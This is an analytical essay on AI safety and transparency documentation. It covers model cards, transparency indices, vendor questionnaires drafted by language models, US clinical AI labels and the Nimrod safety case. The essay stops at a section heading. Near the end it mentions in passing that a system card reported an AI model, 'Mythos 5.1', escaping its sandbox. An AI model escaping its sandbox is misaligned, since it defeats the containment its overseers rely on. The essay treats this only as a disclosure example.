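Whether researchers find an answer also depends on how they search. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. Someone using a keyword search, or a hurried buyer, could easily mistake an oddly labelled answer for a missing one. In their sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially, and more than 90% covered the model's architecture. These figures are higher than those Liang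 and colleagues found in 32,111 cards, but the samples are too different for the increase to show progress.

Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models against a weighted list of topics. xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a ranking of AI companies. Both scores could be right, because the Index is based on Grok 3 and covers in detail the training data, computing power and how people use the model, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1 and gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. But a buyer who saw only one score would get a very different impression of xAI depending on which one it was.

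*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting AI test results in a common format, also warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that their testing was good, which it calls "safetywashing". The score measures only how much they documented, so a developer can get a high score for a weak test by filling in every field.

### Company reports on social impact

Large developers have far more staff than a typical Hugging Face user, but they leave many fields empty too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their model releases on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. The scale separates bare assertions from evidence, which a yes/no count would not do. A topic scored 0 if the developer reported nothing, 1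 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

Reports from industry averaged 0.56 out of 3, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because someone who sets out to study bias will naturally describe it in detail. Only 8% of all the reports covered the labour of data workers and content moderators at all.

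Reporting on some subjects has also become less detailed over time. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Environmental reporting averaged 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only five models, but Reuel and colleagues found the same decline when they followed individual developers from one release to the next.

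Anthropic, which publishes some of the longest system cards, averaged 0.51 across the seven topics and zero on environmental costs. Google averaged 1.30. These averages show that a developer can write a great deal about one group of risks and almost nothing about another. But each average covers several releases and predates the longest cards, so the averages don't show that developers covered social topics less because their cards got longer.

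### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes/no indicators, and the average score was about 41. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, which supports the idea that assessors find it easier to judge whether information is present than how good it is.

The average was 58 in 2024, but much of the fall since then may come from changes to the questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

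Fewer companies gave the answers that would most help someone check a safety claim. All 13 companies published their terms of use and a log of changes. Twelve published tests of what their model could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, and three published evidence of how well the safeguards worked. None provided what an outsider would need to repeat the safeguard tests.

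### Why developers leave fields blank

Fatigue is a poor explanation for most of these gaps. The original model card puts intended uses and out-of-scope uses under the same heading, the second of nine, yet developers in Bhat and colleagues' sample described intended uses far more often. The two questions are too close together for fatigue to explain the difference. It is more likely that developers skip out-of-scope uses because describing them takes more thought and may put people off, whereas describing intended uses helps attract users.

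Secrecy explains some blank fields better. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about training data, and that disclosing a system's risks could expose them to further claims. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment is "a touchy subject" that companies leave out to avoid looking bad.

In other cases the developer has no result to report. Several interviewees said that many social impacts have no good tests, and Reuel and colleagues conclude that a lack of reliable methods helps explain the gaps on privacy and data labour. A longer form can't supply a missing measurement, but it may reveal that nobody has made one. Other questions don't apply, such as what a developer paid for data licences when it licensed no data.

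Workload plays some part. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on 100 indicators within four weeks, and one declined because its team was too busy. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. There were 100 indicators in both years, so length alone can't explain the drop, though the newer indicators may have taken more work.

The companies' responses to their first scores are better evidence. Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft scores, and the companies then clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators. Scores rose by nearly 10 points on average. The companies evidently had some of the missing information, or could get it within weeks, and supplied it once Wan and colleagues had pointed out the gaps and were about to publish the results. IBM finished with 95 points out of 100, including all 34 for data, computing power and other inputs,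 so a willing company can complete a form of this length.

All this fits the prediction from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work that developers will fill in what somebody checks or rewards. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Hugging Face promotes model cards but doesn't check their content when a developer publishes a model, and Bhat and colleagues found about as much information in its cards as in GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. The evidence is only correlational, and companies that care about transparency may both answer more and welcome more checking.

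A form's designer can make blanks easier to interpret. Wan and colleagues give a company credit if it says it lacks a piece of information and names the organisation that has it, such as the cloud provider that knows how much electricity the training used. They also narrowed some questions that companies had ignored. For example, they now ask about the five largest sources of training data instead of all of them. This reduces the work of answering without changing the number of questions, so a simple count of questions would miss it.

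### Two frontier models on the same safety questions

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 was much longer than Google's model card for Gemini 2.5, so these two 2025 releases allow a rough comparison of long and short safety documents. The comparison is rough because Wan and colleagues scored everything the two companies had disclosed, not just the cards, and because Google had the advantage of submitting its own report. The table shows which of each company's answers were detailed enough to earn the point.

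| Question | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What did risk tests before release find, as published at release? | Yes | No |
| Which outside parties did the company hire to test for risks? | Yes | No |
| Which safeguards did it train into the model? | Yes | Yes |
| Which risk is each safeguard for? | Yes | No |
| How well do the safeguards work? | Yes | No |
| How does it protect the model from theft? | Yes | Yes |
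| What code and prompts would repeat the risk tests? | No | No |
| What code and prompts would repeat the safeguard tests? | No | No |

Anthropic answered six of the eight questions and Google answered two, so the company with the longer card gave more information on these subjects. A reader who wanted to know whether the safeguards worked would have learned more from Anthropic's documents. Google's "No" on risk tests doesn't mean that it ran no tests, because the indicator also requires a company to publish the results at release.

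The ranking changes with the subject. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 points for training data, computing power and other inputs, while Google earned at least five. Google also scored higher on the social impacts that Reuel and colleagues assessed. Anthropic's extra pages were about the risks it had chosen to cover.

Specialists had to work hard to find the answers. For six companies, including Anthropic, Wan and colleagues searched the public documents and had an AI agent search them too. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. A buyer's reviewer with only an afternoon would surely miss more. The agent did worst on questions about how companies built their models, which usually required close reading of a few documents.

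Comparing the answers is even harder, because only two of the eight questions, on the list of safeguards and on theft, have answers from both companies. Even for those two, a point means only that the company disclosed enough. A buyer can't tell from two adequate descriptions of security measures which model is easier to steal.

Outsiders couldn't fully check either company's test results, because neither published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Of the 13 companies, only IBM did. Anthropic's results are still better than bare assertions, since it reported specific tests and named outside testers whom a buyer could contact. But the longer document did no more to answer the two questions that would have allowed an independent check.

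California is trying to supply that check by law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. The law relies on the leading developers to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, the report still lists how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be among the choices California has to make.

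Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which developers set out how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades those of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. But frameworks contain commitments, so a more detailed one mostly gives readers more commitments. California could require longer frameworks and still not learn whether any company had kept its commitments. It would probably learn more by requiring the code and prompts for a few important risk tests and having an independent team rerun them.

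## Vendor questionnaires and answers written by AI

Most buyers of AI systems can't make a developer rerun its tests, so they send a questionnaire. These forms grew out of older ones on computer security, and nearly all the evidence on how vendors answer them comes from that field. Much of that evidence comes from companies that sell an alternative to questionnaires.

### How suppliers fill in the forms

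*No Silver Bullet* (Asadi, Biering et al., 2025) reports interviews with 16 people at small and medium-sized Danish software companies. The companies' large customers sent them similar but not identical forms of 75 to 300 questions. Some suppliers found the forms useful for spotting their own weak areas. One supplier asked customers to explain questions it didn't understand, and more than once the customer admitted "we don't even know what we're asking".

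SecurityScorecard's *The Questionnaire Trap* (2026) mentions suppliers that receive 37 or more requests a month. In SC Media's *Time to streamline security questionnaires*, Vanta's security chief estimates that each form takes 5 to 15 hours. At that rate, 37 requests would take 185 to 555 hours a month, enough to keep one to four people busy full time. SecurityScorecard sells security ratings and Vanta sells software for demonstrating security, so both have reason to choose high figures.

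A supplier with this workload usually keeps a library of approved answers. When a form arrives, often with a sale depending on it, an analyst pastes in the closest stored answers and sends the remaining questions to the engineering, legal or data teams. Somebody then signs off on the whole form.

Suppose a customer asks "Do you encrypt customer data?" and the vendor's answer library contains a "yes" that an engineer approved in the spring. In the summer, the vendor added a chatbot that keeps unencrypted logs. The stored answer still matches the question, so the vendor's analyst pastes it in. Nobody has lied, but the answer is now wrong, and nothing in the question would prompt the analyst to ask the chatbot team.

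If the supplier corrects the answer to "no", the customer may demand a fix before signing, and the salesperson may miss the deadline. A branching form would add follow-up questions, and survey respondents misreport to avoid these. The new answer would also go out to every later customer. A "yes" causes no trouble unless somebody checks it, and staff can defend it by pointing to a company policy that requires encryption. Even fairly honest suppliers will therefore tend to answer "yes" to status questions.

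Buyers often accept these answers. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, also written for Vanta, writes that many buyers consider a supplier secure simply because it returned the form. In RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020), a survey of 154 risk managers, 81% reported that at least three quarters of their suppliers passed with no exceptions.

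So many perfect scores are hard to believe on a long form. If a supplier had a 98% chance of meeting each of 100 requirements, independently of the others, it would meet them all only 13% of the time. For three quarters of suppliers to honestly earn a perfect score, that chance would have to be 99.7%. Safeguards tend to go together, because a careful company has most of them, so honest perfect scores are more common than this calculation suggests. They should still become rarer as forms get longer, so a buyer has more reason to doubt a perfect score on 100 questions than on ten.

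### How far buyers trust the answers, and one official check

Only 34% of the managers in the 2020 survey said they believed suppliers' answers, and 14% were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. RiskRecon sells security ratings and recruited many respondents at its own workshops, so the sample may over-represent people who were already unhappy with questionnaires. Both Vanta articles repeat the 34% figure, which makes one small survey look like a broad consensus.

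The managers distrusted the answers about equally, however many questions they asked. If length were the main problem, those with short forms should have trusted the answers more. This is weak evidence, because only about a fifth of the organisations, or roughly 30 respondents at most, asked more than 100 questions. The managers may also have been unable to tell which answers were true.

RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024) found that only 4% of its 112 respondents were highly confident that answers matched reality, and that questionnaires had become longer. The earlier figure of 14% measured confidence that suppliers met the requirements. A manager could believe that without believing the answers were accurate, or the reverse, so the two figures don't show that longer forms reduced confidence.

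A much larger survey, *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), covered 1,465 practitioners and comes from ProcessUnity, which sells assessment software. In it, 53% thought their supplier assessments were effective, 49% measured whether they were, and 63% said a single assessment took their team more than 40 hours. Ninety percent of organisations reported at least one breach or security incident caused by a supplier in the past year, compared with 23% in the 2024 survey. Such incidents are unlikely to have quadrupled in two years. The surveys probably reached different kinds of organisation or counted different things, so neither is a sound basis for estimating how often questionnaires fail.

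These are all opinions about accuracy, but a legal case allows a direct comparison between the score one company reported and the score an outsider gave it. According to the US Department of Justice, the American defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its security controls in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The law firm Alston & Bird says the company had put only 22% of the required controls in place.

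The case became public because it ended in a fraud settlement, so it can't show how common such errors are. Eighteen months also passed between the two scores, although a company is unlikely to lose most of its safeguards in that time. The case does show that a self-assessment can be wrong by most of the scale, even when the customer is a government that can take the supplier to court. Insurers could compare answers with later claims for many companies, since they hold both.

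### How software drafts an answer

Many suppliers now use a language model to answer questionnaires. A typical system works like this:

1. It cuts the supplier's policies, certificates and past answers into short, overlapping passages.
2. A program called an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system converts the buyer's question in the same way and picks out the closest passages. A second model may then rank them by relevance.
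4. The language model receives the question and the chosen passages and writes an answer.
5. An employee approves or corrects it.

Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, used nearly the same method to check documents instead of writing answers. Their system judges whether a company's security policy covers the 93 controls in ISO 27002, an international standard. They state that a pass means only that the policy covers the control, not that the company has implemented it or that it works.

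Answers drafted by AI can also reflect a vendor's written policy rather than its practice. If a policy requires managers to review access rights every three months, the software will answer "yes" to a question about quarterly reviews, even if the last review was 14 months ago. The buyer may then run its own software over the same policy and find that the policy supports the answer, even though nobody has looked at the system.

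### Tests of automatic model cards

Researchers have tested automatic drafting more carefully on model cards than on vendor questionnaires. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) took 48 popular models from Hugging Face and removed their cards. They gave each model's remaining files, and its research paper if there was one, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. They told it to fill in a standard template using only that material, cite a source for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the material had no answer.

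A jury of language models then compared each section with the files. It found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 averaged 1.41 faulty sections each, or about 31 in total, which is roughly 3% of the sections the software had filled in.

In about 60% of the errors, the card didn't match the source it cited, for instance on the size of a dataset. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, such as inferring from a model's name which language it specializes in. In the remaining 17%, the jury couldn't verify the citation, half the time because the researchers had removed or shortened files and half the time because the sources contradicted each other.

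The true error rate may be higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the writer and one of the two main jurors, and nobody checked the jury's decisions by hand. People did check a companion tool that used an older Gemini model only to rearrange existing cards under standard headings. They found added or misread content in 10% of sections. The tool invented intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, and it added broad claims about safety practices to the card for one DeepSeek model. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

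Automation didn't produce fuller cards overall. By a count of Toma and colleagues' figures, the software left about 35% of fields empty and the human authors left 33%. The two left different fields empty, though, and the software left many more empty when the researchers withheld the research paper.

| Field | Empty in human cards | Empty in software's cards | Empty without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
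| Intended uses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Out-of-scope uses | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Training datasets | 6% | 35% | 65% |
| Test results | 29% | 42% | 88% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 31% | 69% |
| Caveats | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| Memory needed to load the model | 63% | 38% | 50% |

The last column covers only the 26 models that had a paper. The software was better than people at reporting technical details that a program can find in the files, such as memory requirements. It was worse at caveats, probably because developers know about weaknesses that they never wrote down anywhere else. It usually left a field empty when it lacked information, but it described intended uses for every model, even without the paper. A reader would struggle to tell which of those descriptions came from the developer and which the software had inferred.

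*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets. To make each reference, three language models drafted a card from a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page, and a fourth merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. Ten language models then wrote the cards from the papers alone.

The best of the ten models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 4.50 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source on model cards and filled in 79% of the fields that the references contained. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.32 on faithfulness but filled in only 22%. So a card can contain few false statements and still omit most of the information. Across all the models, completeness was above 70% for basic facts about the model and below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance.

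Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness, but the same model came first on both, so the trade-off can't be very strict. That model may have had an advantage because it had selected the evidence for the reference cards.

### Whether length still matters when software answers

Software doesn't tire, so it can answer question 280 as thoroughly as question 3. That removes one of the main reasons to expect worse answers on a long form. Using AI also costs much less than having staff write the answers, so a supplier could fully answer a rare but important question that its staff would once have rushed. If fatigue were the only problem with long forms, buyers could stop worrying about length.

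Software also has trouble with length, more in the documents it reads than in the form it fills in. When Zhang and colleagues gave their best model the code repository and web page as well as the paper, its results barely improved. They conclude that it misses facts scattered through long texts. Toma and colleagues had to shorten or remove files for 22 of their 48 models because they were too long for Gemini. A supplier with thousands of pages of policies may get a confident answer based on the wrong page.

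If nobody has tested for a hazard, an AI program has no result to report. A tired employee might leave that question blank or write an obviously thin answer, which at least warns the assessor, but a language model can write several fluent paragraphs about the company's commitment to testing. SecurityScorecard similarly warns that errors are harder to detect when software draws on an outdated document or reports a control that doesn't exist in practice.

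A person still has to approve the answers, and that person gets tired. If 3% of drafted answers are wrong, a 300-question form contains about nine errors and a 20-question form has less than one. At a minute per answer, checking the long form takes five hours, nearly all of it spent on correct answers. The food inspectors cited fewer violations late in the day, and a reviewer is likely to miss more errors late in a long form. People can find faults when they look for them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), practitioners examined a complete risk assessment written by a language model, and none of them rated it trustworthy. But a sales team may look less carefully than these practitioners did, because its task is to send the document rather than evaluate it.

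Using AI to answer questionnaires may also make them longer. A risk consultant quoted by SecurityScorecard describes organisations that started with a standard questionnaire, added five questions when new regulations arrived and ten more when AI became a concern, and ended up with a "Frankenstein of questions". Suppliers' complaints are one of the few things that limit this growth. One Danish company told a small customer that the customer would have to pay for the certificates it wanted. A supplier whose software answers in minutes has less reason to object, so buyers may keep adding questions. No known study has tested this prediction.

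The best reply is that, besides writing answers, software can attach a source to each one, compare hundreds of them and flag any conflicts, which few employees would have time to do. In Zhang and colleagues' test, two human raters gave the merged and checked cards higher marks than an unedited draft. One rater's average rose from 3.7 to about 4.4 out of 5, and the other's from 3.0 to about 3.7. SecurityScorecard suggests that buyers use software to compare a supplier's claims with what outsiders can observe of its security.

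This could make a long form more informative than a short one, provided that somebody checks the sources, because most of the errors in Toma and colleagues' cards came with a citation that didn't support them. The kind of source matters too. For three years before it reported its score of 104, MORSECORP had no consolidated written plan describing how it met the security requirements, so software that had to cite such a plan would have found nothing. Today a language model could write the plan in minutes, and a second model could cite it.

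Records that the system uses or produces are harder to get wrong by accident. The software's card for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, listed 80 audio channels and cited the research paper, but the model's configuration file, which sets how the program runs, lists 128. A supplier's software could likewise check a policy that promises encryption against the database's settings.

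## What readers do with long safety documents

Most people who use a finished safety document cannot compare it with the system's settings, so they depend on what they read. A reader who stops at page 10 will miss a flaw that the developer discloses on page 140. Researchers have seldom studied how people read AI documents. In the most relevant experiment, people did better work with a short card than with a full report, but the two differed in more than length.

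### An experiment with a short card

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) condenses the usual contents of an AI impact assessment into a card. The top gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. Below that, a table pairs each risk with the measures against it, and grids of ticked boxes show whom the risks affect and what data the system collects. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a longer, conventional report on the same topics.

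The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each used the card for one system and the report for the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in a supermarket car park. The developers and compliance experts wrote an email advising an ethics committee to accept or reject the system, while members of the public wrote to the company using it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used. An email that could have been about any AI system got a 1. A 5 required a clear recommendation backed by varied arguments about the particular system.

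| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Across all participants, emails scored much higher on average with the card (3.33) than with the report (2.12). Members of the public using the card even outscored compliance experts using the report.

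The scores measure how well people used the document. An email could earn a 5 whether it recommended or rejected the system, so the scores don't show whether people with the card would turn down more unsafe systems. The scoring guide also gave credit for discussing risks and mitigations. The card lists these side by side in a table, so a participant could score fairly well by copying from it.

Length is only one possible reason for the card's success. Participants complained that the report was wordy, had too much jargon and irrelevant detail, and lacked visual elements. A plainly written two-page report might have done as well as the card. Participants also spent less than ten minutes, on average, reading the document and writing the email. A compliance officer with a whole day might get more out of the report, and even in that short time some participants preferred it because it gave them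 more material for their arguments.

Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to isolating length. In 2023, Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of an AI model card. People considered the longer version less understandable, but the shorter one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. These are impressions, and someone can find a card easy to read and still misunderstand it.

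### What clinicians want to know

A short document can still leave out what its reader needs. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about AI tools that support medical decisions. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a tool's output and what to do in response. Cutting a 30-page document to one page of accuracy figures would not give these clinicians that information.

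The clinicians also learned about the tools by trying them out, and they largely let their institutions decide which tools to trust and who was accountable for them. If that is common, the people who most need a tool's documentation work on hospital committees and seldom see the patient. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common it is, and people don't always read the information they say they want.

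*Evaluation Cards* describes a website that shows the same AI test results in one mode for researchers and another for policymakers. Readers can also trace a headline score to its source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, rests on the advanced section of one version. In interviews, twelve people who work on AI evaluation or policy said which details were essential to them, and their answers varied with their jobs. The interviews are a sensible basis for a design, but they don't show that the design helps anyone make better decisions.

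### The US labels for clinical AI

American hospitals have recently had something like a mandatory model card. Since January 2025, electronic health record software has had to display 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool its developer supplies, such as a sepsis alert, to keep its federal certification. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known limits, training data and performance.

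The 31 short fields in an HTI-1 label take much less reading than a 200-page system card. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, lists all the attributes on its second page. According to *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for academic medical centres, a clinician using a sepsis tool should be able to see them without leaving the clinical workflow.

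On December 22, 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which issued the rule, proposed removing the labels (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). The office wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified any attribute (Federal Register, 2025). It also knew of no public evidence that the labels had improved patient care, for example by leading a hospital to remove an untested algorithm.

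The proposal doesn't say how often clinicians opened the labels. The office relied on developers' reports that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and cited a letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for the companies that had to produce the labels. These companies know their customers and may well be right. But the office did have usage figures for another feature it wanted to drop from the programme. Epic, a large health records vendor, had reported that its customers reconciled 66 million medications with that feature.

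The lack of evidence about patient care also means less than it seems to. When the office introduced the labels, it predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because hospitals would choose more accurate tools. After less than one year, it declared that such benefits weren't appearing. A hospital that read a label and decided against a tool would have had little reason to publish that decision.

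The office also had reasons unrelated to whether anyone read the labels. A new executive order called for removing barriers to AI development, and developers objected that the rule covered them but not the many other technology companies selling similar tools. Developers also complained about a separate duty to support predictive tools that used any standard data field, even the type of a patient's phone number. So some of the burden came from building software rather than writing labels.

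The office released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and the labels stop being mandatory on December 28. It had proposed eliminating 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to a comment letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026). Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it cut 14 and revised seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes this as a significant retreat, but the office still dropped the label requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that developers no longer have to show how they manage the risks of their predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost.

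Nonalgorithmic reports that the office justified the final decision partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, and that a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) makes the same argument at more length. On this view, hospitals needed a standard set of facts to compare vendors and audit tools, and without it each hospital has to make its own enquiries about every algorithm.

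The critics are at least partly right about the intended readers. The office originally assumed that the attributes would help organisations as well as professionals decide whether to use a tool. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a summary from an association for health information professionals, likewise expected organisations to use them to judge whether a tool was fair, valid and safe. Who paid for a tool, for example, matters more to a buyer than to a doctor on a night shift. In a Medicare pilot that Nonalgorithmic describes, the companies whose AI reviews requests for treatment are paid partly from the savings on denials.

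But the critics don't offer usage figures either. The guide for academic medical centres requires the attributes when a hospital adopts a new tool, which shows that somebody planned to use them. It doesn't show how many committees did, or whether they rejected any tools as a result. No one has established more than that clinicians probably made little use of the labels at the bedside.

This is very weak evidence about length, because nobody gave some hospitals 31 attributes and others five, and the office didn't try a shorter label before removing the requirement. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert has to decide whether to treat a patient, and even a one-line description of the training data wouldn't help much with that. A shorter label might help readers who lack time, but a lack of technical background is a reason to write a different label.

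A proper test would give hospitals either the full label or a five-line version, record who opened it, and check whether their committees noticed the weak tools. The removal may leave vendors with more questions to answer, because a vendor that used to fill in one set of 31 fields could face dozens of overlapping forms if every hospital writes its own list into its contracts.

### The Nimrod safety case

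Professional reviewers can also fail to read the documents they are supposed to check. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

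Engineers had recently written the aircraft's *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Haddon-Cave concluded that preparing it with proper care would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the accident. He also criticised military safety cases in general for being too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail. He suspected that some of the bulk was there to justify contractors' invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor".

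The review describes several other failures, most of which a shorter document wouldn't have fixed. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis but left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. It didn't tell its customer the scale of this at the handover. The Ministry of Defence's project team put someone too junior in charge of the work and didn't supervise it properly. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's reports without reading them. Years of budget cuts and reorganisation had also distracted the ministry from safety.

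A 20-page safety case based on the same unfinished analysis would have missed the same hazard. Length may have made the gap easier to hide, since a reviewer is more likely to notice that 40% of the hazards are open in a short list than in a large set of reports. It may also have discouraged QinetiQ from reading the reports, although an adviser willing to approve unread reports might not have read short ones either.

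One accident can't show how much the safety case's length mattered. Haddon-Cave examined this safety case because the aircraft had crashed. Other aircraft may have had equally long ones and flown without trouble, and the inquiry had no comparison that could separate the effect of length from the effect of bad work. The review is much better evidence that a long safety document can get official approval when nobody has properly done or checked the analysis behind it.

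### A short summary over a full record

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be succinct, but investigators still need the details after an accident. Bogucka and colleagues likewise don't think their card can replace a full report when a company has to back up its claims of compliance. The card gives everyone a short summary, and readers who need the full report can scan a code on the card to open it. A summary also spares assessors many of the irrelevant facts that cause the dilution effect.

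A summary can leave out the bad news. That is roughly what happened at the Nimrod handover, where BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. The card experiment couldn't test for such omissions, because the card and the report covered the same topics. Even so, one developer who used the card suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

An invented example shows what is at stake. A 200-page record with no summary contains one serious finding. A fifth of readers go through the whole record and half of them notice the finding, so 10% learn about it. The developer then adds a summary that everyone reads, and only a twentieth of readers continue to the record. If *s* is the chance that the summary includes the finding, the share of readers who learn about it is

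share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05 × 0.5

This is more than 10% whenever *s* is above about 8%, so on average even a rather poor summary would inform more people than a long record that few finish.

The average is misleading if developers choose what the summary omits. They will be most tempted to omit the finding that could lose them a sale, and publishing a summary without that finding reduces the share of readers who learn of it from 10% to 2.5%. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1's sandbox escape in its summary, but a less candid company could have reported the escape only in the full card and still truthfully claimed to have disclosed it.

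A summary also can't make up for missing information. *Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models and 635 tests, and 96.5% of the results it groups by model, test and measure lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairs of model and test, only one organisation had reported a result. A reader who clicks through from a headline score will often find that the supporting detail is missing. The Regulatory Review suggests a more useful layer of detail beneath the summary for clinical AI, in which developers would publish the source attributes in a form that hospitals' software can read, with a history of every version. A committee could then see, without rereading the whole label, that a vendor had changed its validation results.

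Different readers may need different summaries, as the Dutch interviews suggest. A doctor could get instructions for acting on an alert, and the hospital's committee could get the test results and the tool's known limits. But each extra summary is another chance to leave out a serious finding, so the worst findings should probably appear in every summary.

Regulators or buyers can reduce the developer's discretion by specifying in advance what a summary must contain, such as every failed test, open hazard and unanswered question. For the Nimrod, a first-page statement that about 40% of the hazards were still open would have been hard to miss. Developers could still get around such a rule by running fewer tests or defining failure narrowly.

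Someone independent also has to check the summary against the record. The checker should read the full record first, list its most serious findings, and then see whether the summary includes them. Most people would start with the summary and look up each statement, which exposes false claims but not omissions. With this check, one person reads the full record instead of hundreds. QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent checker for the Nimrod, so a buyer who pays for such a check should ask to see the list of findings.

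## Studies that compare answers with later outcomes

An independent checker can confirm that a summary matches the full record, but not that the record covers what matters. Finding that out requires waiting until some systems have caused harm and others haven't, then comparing what their developers answered. *Predictive validity* is how well answers forecast a later outcome, such as an incident or a failed test. It is the strongest test of a questionnaire because a form can do well on every other measure and still fail this one. For example, suppliers may complete every field and assessors may agree on every score, yet the systems that pass may leak data as often as those that fail.

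For a yes/no question about a safeguard, the simplest measure is the incident rate among suppliers that answered "no" divided by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 3 means that the "no" group had incidents three times as often, and a ratio of 1 means that the answer did not help predict incidents. The best data of this kind come from criminal justice and computer security, where people have filled in long questionnaires for years and somebody has recorded the outcomes.

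### Two facts and a 137-item file

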